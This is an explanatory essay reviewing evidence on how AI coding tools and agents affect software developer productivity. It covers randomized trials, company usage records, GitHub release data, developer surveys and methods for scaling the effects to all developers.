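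Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

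The same trial shows how measuring productivity by the amount of code can mislead. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work but took longer to finish. Someone who saw only the repositories might have concluded that AI had made them much more productive.

### METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories and could use the latest tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In its February report, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

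METR considers these results unreliable because AI had become so popular among developers. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

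Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps from an experiment, the experiment covers only six tasks and shows a reduction from 12 hours to 11, or 8%. Randomly choosing which of those six tasks are done with AI would not correct the underestimate.

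Agents also made time harder to record, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has to decide which task the time belongs to. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

### Experiments and records inside companies

The first trial of Copilot used a much simpler task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is unlike this task, and that the model had probably seen many similar servers in its training data.

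*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combines experiments on 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave a random group access to Copilot's code completion. The combined estimate is a 26% increase in completed tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

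The results at individual companies were much less certain. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture, with larger gains for less experienced developers. These trials tested code completion from early 2024 or before, not agents.

Calculating a tool's impact sometimes requires its adoption rate. Some experiments assign access to a tool but let people decide whether to use it. If access raises a group's output by 6% and only 60% of the group use the tool, the effect on the users is 10% (0.06 / 0.60), assuming access has no effect on the others.

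For more recent agents, the best company evidence comes from usage records. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers' use of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands in a terminal, between January and April 2026. They took engineers who used either tool in the second week of January and estimated, based on colleagues who never used either, how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools.

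Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers tested a false arrival date of October 2025 for the tools, they found almost no change (−1.1%), which suggests that the method doesn't show an effect where there is none. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding these agents, not from AI as a whole.

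Nobody assigned the tools at random, however, and an engineer who expected a busy spring may have had more reason to try one in January. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on at least five. But an engineer who goes on holiday on a Wednesday will use an agent on fewer days that week and merge fewer pull requests, whether or not the agent helps.

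A tool's popularity is also a poor guide to its effect. Many more developers in JetBrains' 2026 survey used Claude Code than Copilot, yet at Microsoft, merged pull requests rose 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. Engineers may have used the two for different tasks, and the researchers suggest that Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's way of working better. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their choices.

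### From more code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI coding tools from one step of software development to the next, using records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people were using AI in ways the records don't show.

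The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted code completion, agents that work under supervision and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

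All these figures come from the same developers, but a company would report an increase of more than 1,600% if it measured lines of code and 30% if it counted releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work that AI doesn't replace, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their model describes what happens when the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and the human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor *G*:

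*G* = [*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the output of the previous one, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code increases the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten increases it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount of code could not raise it much further, because reviewers can only approve what they have time to read.

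In the comparison with the previous year, any growth in GitHub activity unrelated to AI would appear as an effect of the tools. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a big project. The researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Neither step can fully rule out that adopters were about to become busier anyway.

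Their results seem to contradict the 2.6% increase in commits that He and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from counting people instead of projects. If one of ten equally active contributors doubles their commits, the repository's total rises by only 10%. Developers who use AI also work in more repositories, so some of their extra commits go elsewhere. The newer study also includes much stronger agents.

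More releases don't necessarily mean more value. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The figures also leave out software that companies build for their own staff.

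### Why the results differ

The studies tested different tools and measured different things.

| Study | Tools tested | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | Early Copilot | Random assignment, one set task | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot completion, early 2024 or before | Random access at three companies | 26% more completed tasks (6% to 46%) |
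| Daniotti and colleagues | Tools up to the end of 2024 | Same developers over time | 2.4% more commits at 30% AI use |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–2025 | Repositories before and after, with matched controls | 2.6% more commits (−6% to 12%) |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor and Claude, February–June 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 19% more time (2% to 39%) |
| METR, returning developers | Agents, from August 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
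| METR, new developers | Agents, from August 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, January–April 2026 | Adopters and non-adopters at one company | 24% more merged pull requests (14.5% to 33.7%) |
| Demirer and colleagues | Three generations, 2022–2026 | Adopters and similar developers a year earlier | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

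Percentage reductions in time per task aren't directly comparable with percentage increases in tasks completed. Someone who needs 20% less time per task can complete 25% more tasks in the same time (1 / 0.80 = 1.25), and someone who needs 56% less can complete 127% more. Pull requests also range from a corrected typo to a new feature.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used only five. They conclude that the tools can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet justify a simple claim about all settings.

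The trend in the table is broadly consistent with better tools having larger effects. METR estimated that tasks took 19% more time with AI for all 16 developers in its first trial, and 18% less time in its second trial for the 10 who returned. But the studies with the strongest designs tested the oldest tools. No study in the table randomly assigned the use of agents from the second half of 2026, and such a trial will be difficult to run because some developers refuse to work without AI.

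### What developers say they save

Asking developers how much time AI saves them is far easier than running a trial. JetBrains asked AI users this in 2025 and reports separately on those who said they save more than one hour a week and those who said they save eight or more. Eight hours is 20% of a 40-hour week. Developers in METR's trial also believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, but they had actually become slower.

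The JetBrains respondents weren't necessarily wrong, since they did many kinds of work and METR's first trial had only 16 participants. But like METR's participants, they had to imagine how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it. Someone who finds AI less tiring may also remember the work as faster.

Other self-reports are even higher. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart from early 2026 in which technical workers say AI makes their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

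DORA asks people how AI has affected their productivity, on a seven-point scale from "extremely decreased" to "extremely increased". The answers show the direction of the perceived effect, but nobody can convert "slightly increased" into hours or money.

DORA's 2025 report also compared respondents' AI use with their accounts of how their teams release software. Respondents who used AI more tended to report faster but less stable delivery, meaning more releases that fail or need urgent repairs. This fits He and colleagues' finding of more code and more complexity in Cursor projects. The correlation could also arise without any effect of AI, if teams that release quickly and tolerate more failures are the first to try new tools.

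### Continued use and payment

Adoption figures are still some evidence of value. Developers who gain nothing from a tool have little reason to open it every day for months, and companies have little reason to renew its licences. METR also had trouble recruiting developers at $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves, because some were unwilling to do half of it without AI.

Developers may value something other than speed, though. Most participants in METR's first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Less effort benefits developers, but it doesn't mean they produce more software.

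A renewed subscription also shows only that the buyer expects the benefit to exceed the price. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself by saving 20 minutes a month, so a company could sensibly renew it even if the effect on total output were too small to measure. Heavy use of agents can cost far more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report by *Fortune* that the heaviest user at Meta may have cost the company over $1.4 million in 30 days. Continuing to pay such a bill would be stronger evidence of value if someone had checked what the company got for the money.

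Some use of AI coding tools has little to do with their value. At Microsoft, engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if colleagues in the same part of the company already used it. These engineers may have seen the tool work well, or felt expected to use it. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon closed an internal ranking of employees' AI use after some employees manipulated it.

Continued use is better evidence of a tool's usefulness than first use. Engineers who already used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI but less likely to keep using it, so a count of everyone who had tried it would have overstated its appeal to that group. Use can also fall for reasons unrelated to usefulness. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences.

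### Scaling an effect to all developers

A trial shows how much AI helps the people who use it. To estimate the effect on all developers, economists also need to know how many people use it and for how much of their work:

total time saved = share of developers using AI × share of their work affected × time saved on that work

Suppose that 68% of developers use AI regularly, the share who used agents daily in JetBrains' 2026 survey. If coding tasks take up 40% of their time and AI reduces the time spent on those tasks by 18%, METR's estimate for its returning developers, the total saving is 0.68 × 0.40 × 0.18, or 4.9% of all developers' working time.

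| What changes | Share using AI | Share of work affected | Time saved on that work | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 68% | 40% | 18% | 4.9% |
| Lower survey figure | 47% | 40% | 18% | 3.4% |
| Higher survey figure | 90% | 40% | 18% | 6.5% |
| Less of the work affected | 68% | 20% | 18% | 2.4% |
| More of the work affected | 68% | 60% | 18% | 7.3% |
| Lower end of METR's interval | 68% | 40% | −9% | −2.4% |
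| Upper end of METR's interval | 68% | 40% | 38% | 10.3% |

Using the highest survey figure instead of the lowest nearly doubles the result, while going from one end of METR's interval to the other changes it from a loss of 2.4% to a saving of 10.3%. Better trials would therefore narrow the range of results more than better surveys would.

The three factors also depend on one another. The 90% includes people who use AI only once a week or so, and they probably save less time than daily users. Multiplying the broadest adoption figure by an effect measured among enthusiasts would overstate the impact. An effect on a developer's total output, such as 24% more merged pull requests, already covers the whole job, so multiplying it by the share of work affected would understate the impact.

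Daniotti and colleagues made a similar calculation in dollars. They estimate that US employers pay $400–600 billion a year in wages for coding tasks. Applying their own 2.4% effect gives $9.6–14.4 billion a year in value. Using the average 8.2% increase in commits and merged pull requests from other studies raises the estimate to $33–49 billion, and using effects from trials that measured task completion raises it to $64–96 billion. All three estimates use the same wages and almost the same level of AI use at the end of 2024, so nearly all of the sevenfold difference comes from the assumed effect. The researchers also value each additional unit of code at the old wage, although code may be worth less when AI makes it plentiful.

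Adoption figures are most useful in estimating impact when they show change over time. If the effect per user and the share of work affected had stayed the same, the rise in Stack Overflow's figure from 44% in 2023 to 83% in 2026 would have nearly doubled the total effect. Economists who ignored that rise would have underestimated the 2026 total by nearly half, even with a perfect estimate of the effect per user.

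### What an SDK count indicates

A count of repositories with an LLM SDK can't replace any factor in this calculation, because it doesn't show how developers wrote the code.

DORA's survey has separate questions on whether people use AI tools in their work and whether they build AI into software, by integrating models into applications or adding features such as chatbots for their users.

An SDK count is evidence of what developers are trying to build. Rapid growth suggests that more of them expect a language model to be useful inside a program, or at least want to learn how to include one. The count can also help estimate how many projects might be affected if a model provider raised its prices or withdrew a model. If those programs save time, they will mostly save it for the people who use them, such as customer service staff whose chatbot answers routine questions. Measuring that benefit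 would require comparing the staff's work with and without the chatbot.

AI coding tools may still contribute to the growth in repositories that use an LLM SDK. Demirer and colleagues found that developers worked in about 50% more repositories after adopting the tools, and some of those repositories presumably call a model. But the tools would also increase the number of games, websites and payroll programs. The share of new projects that use an SDK would therefore be a better sign of growing interest in building on LLMs than the number that do, though it would still not show how long the projects took to write.
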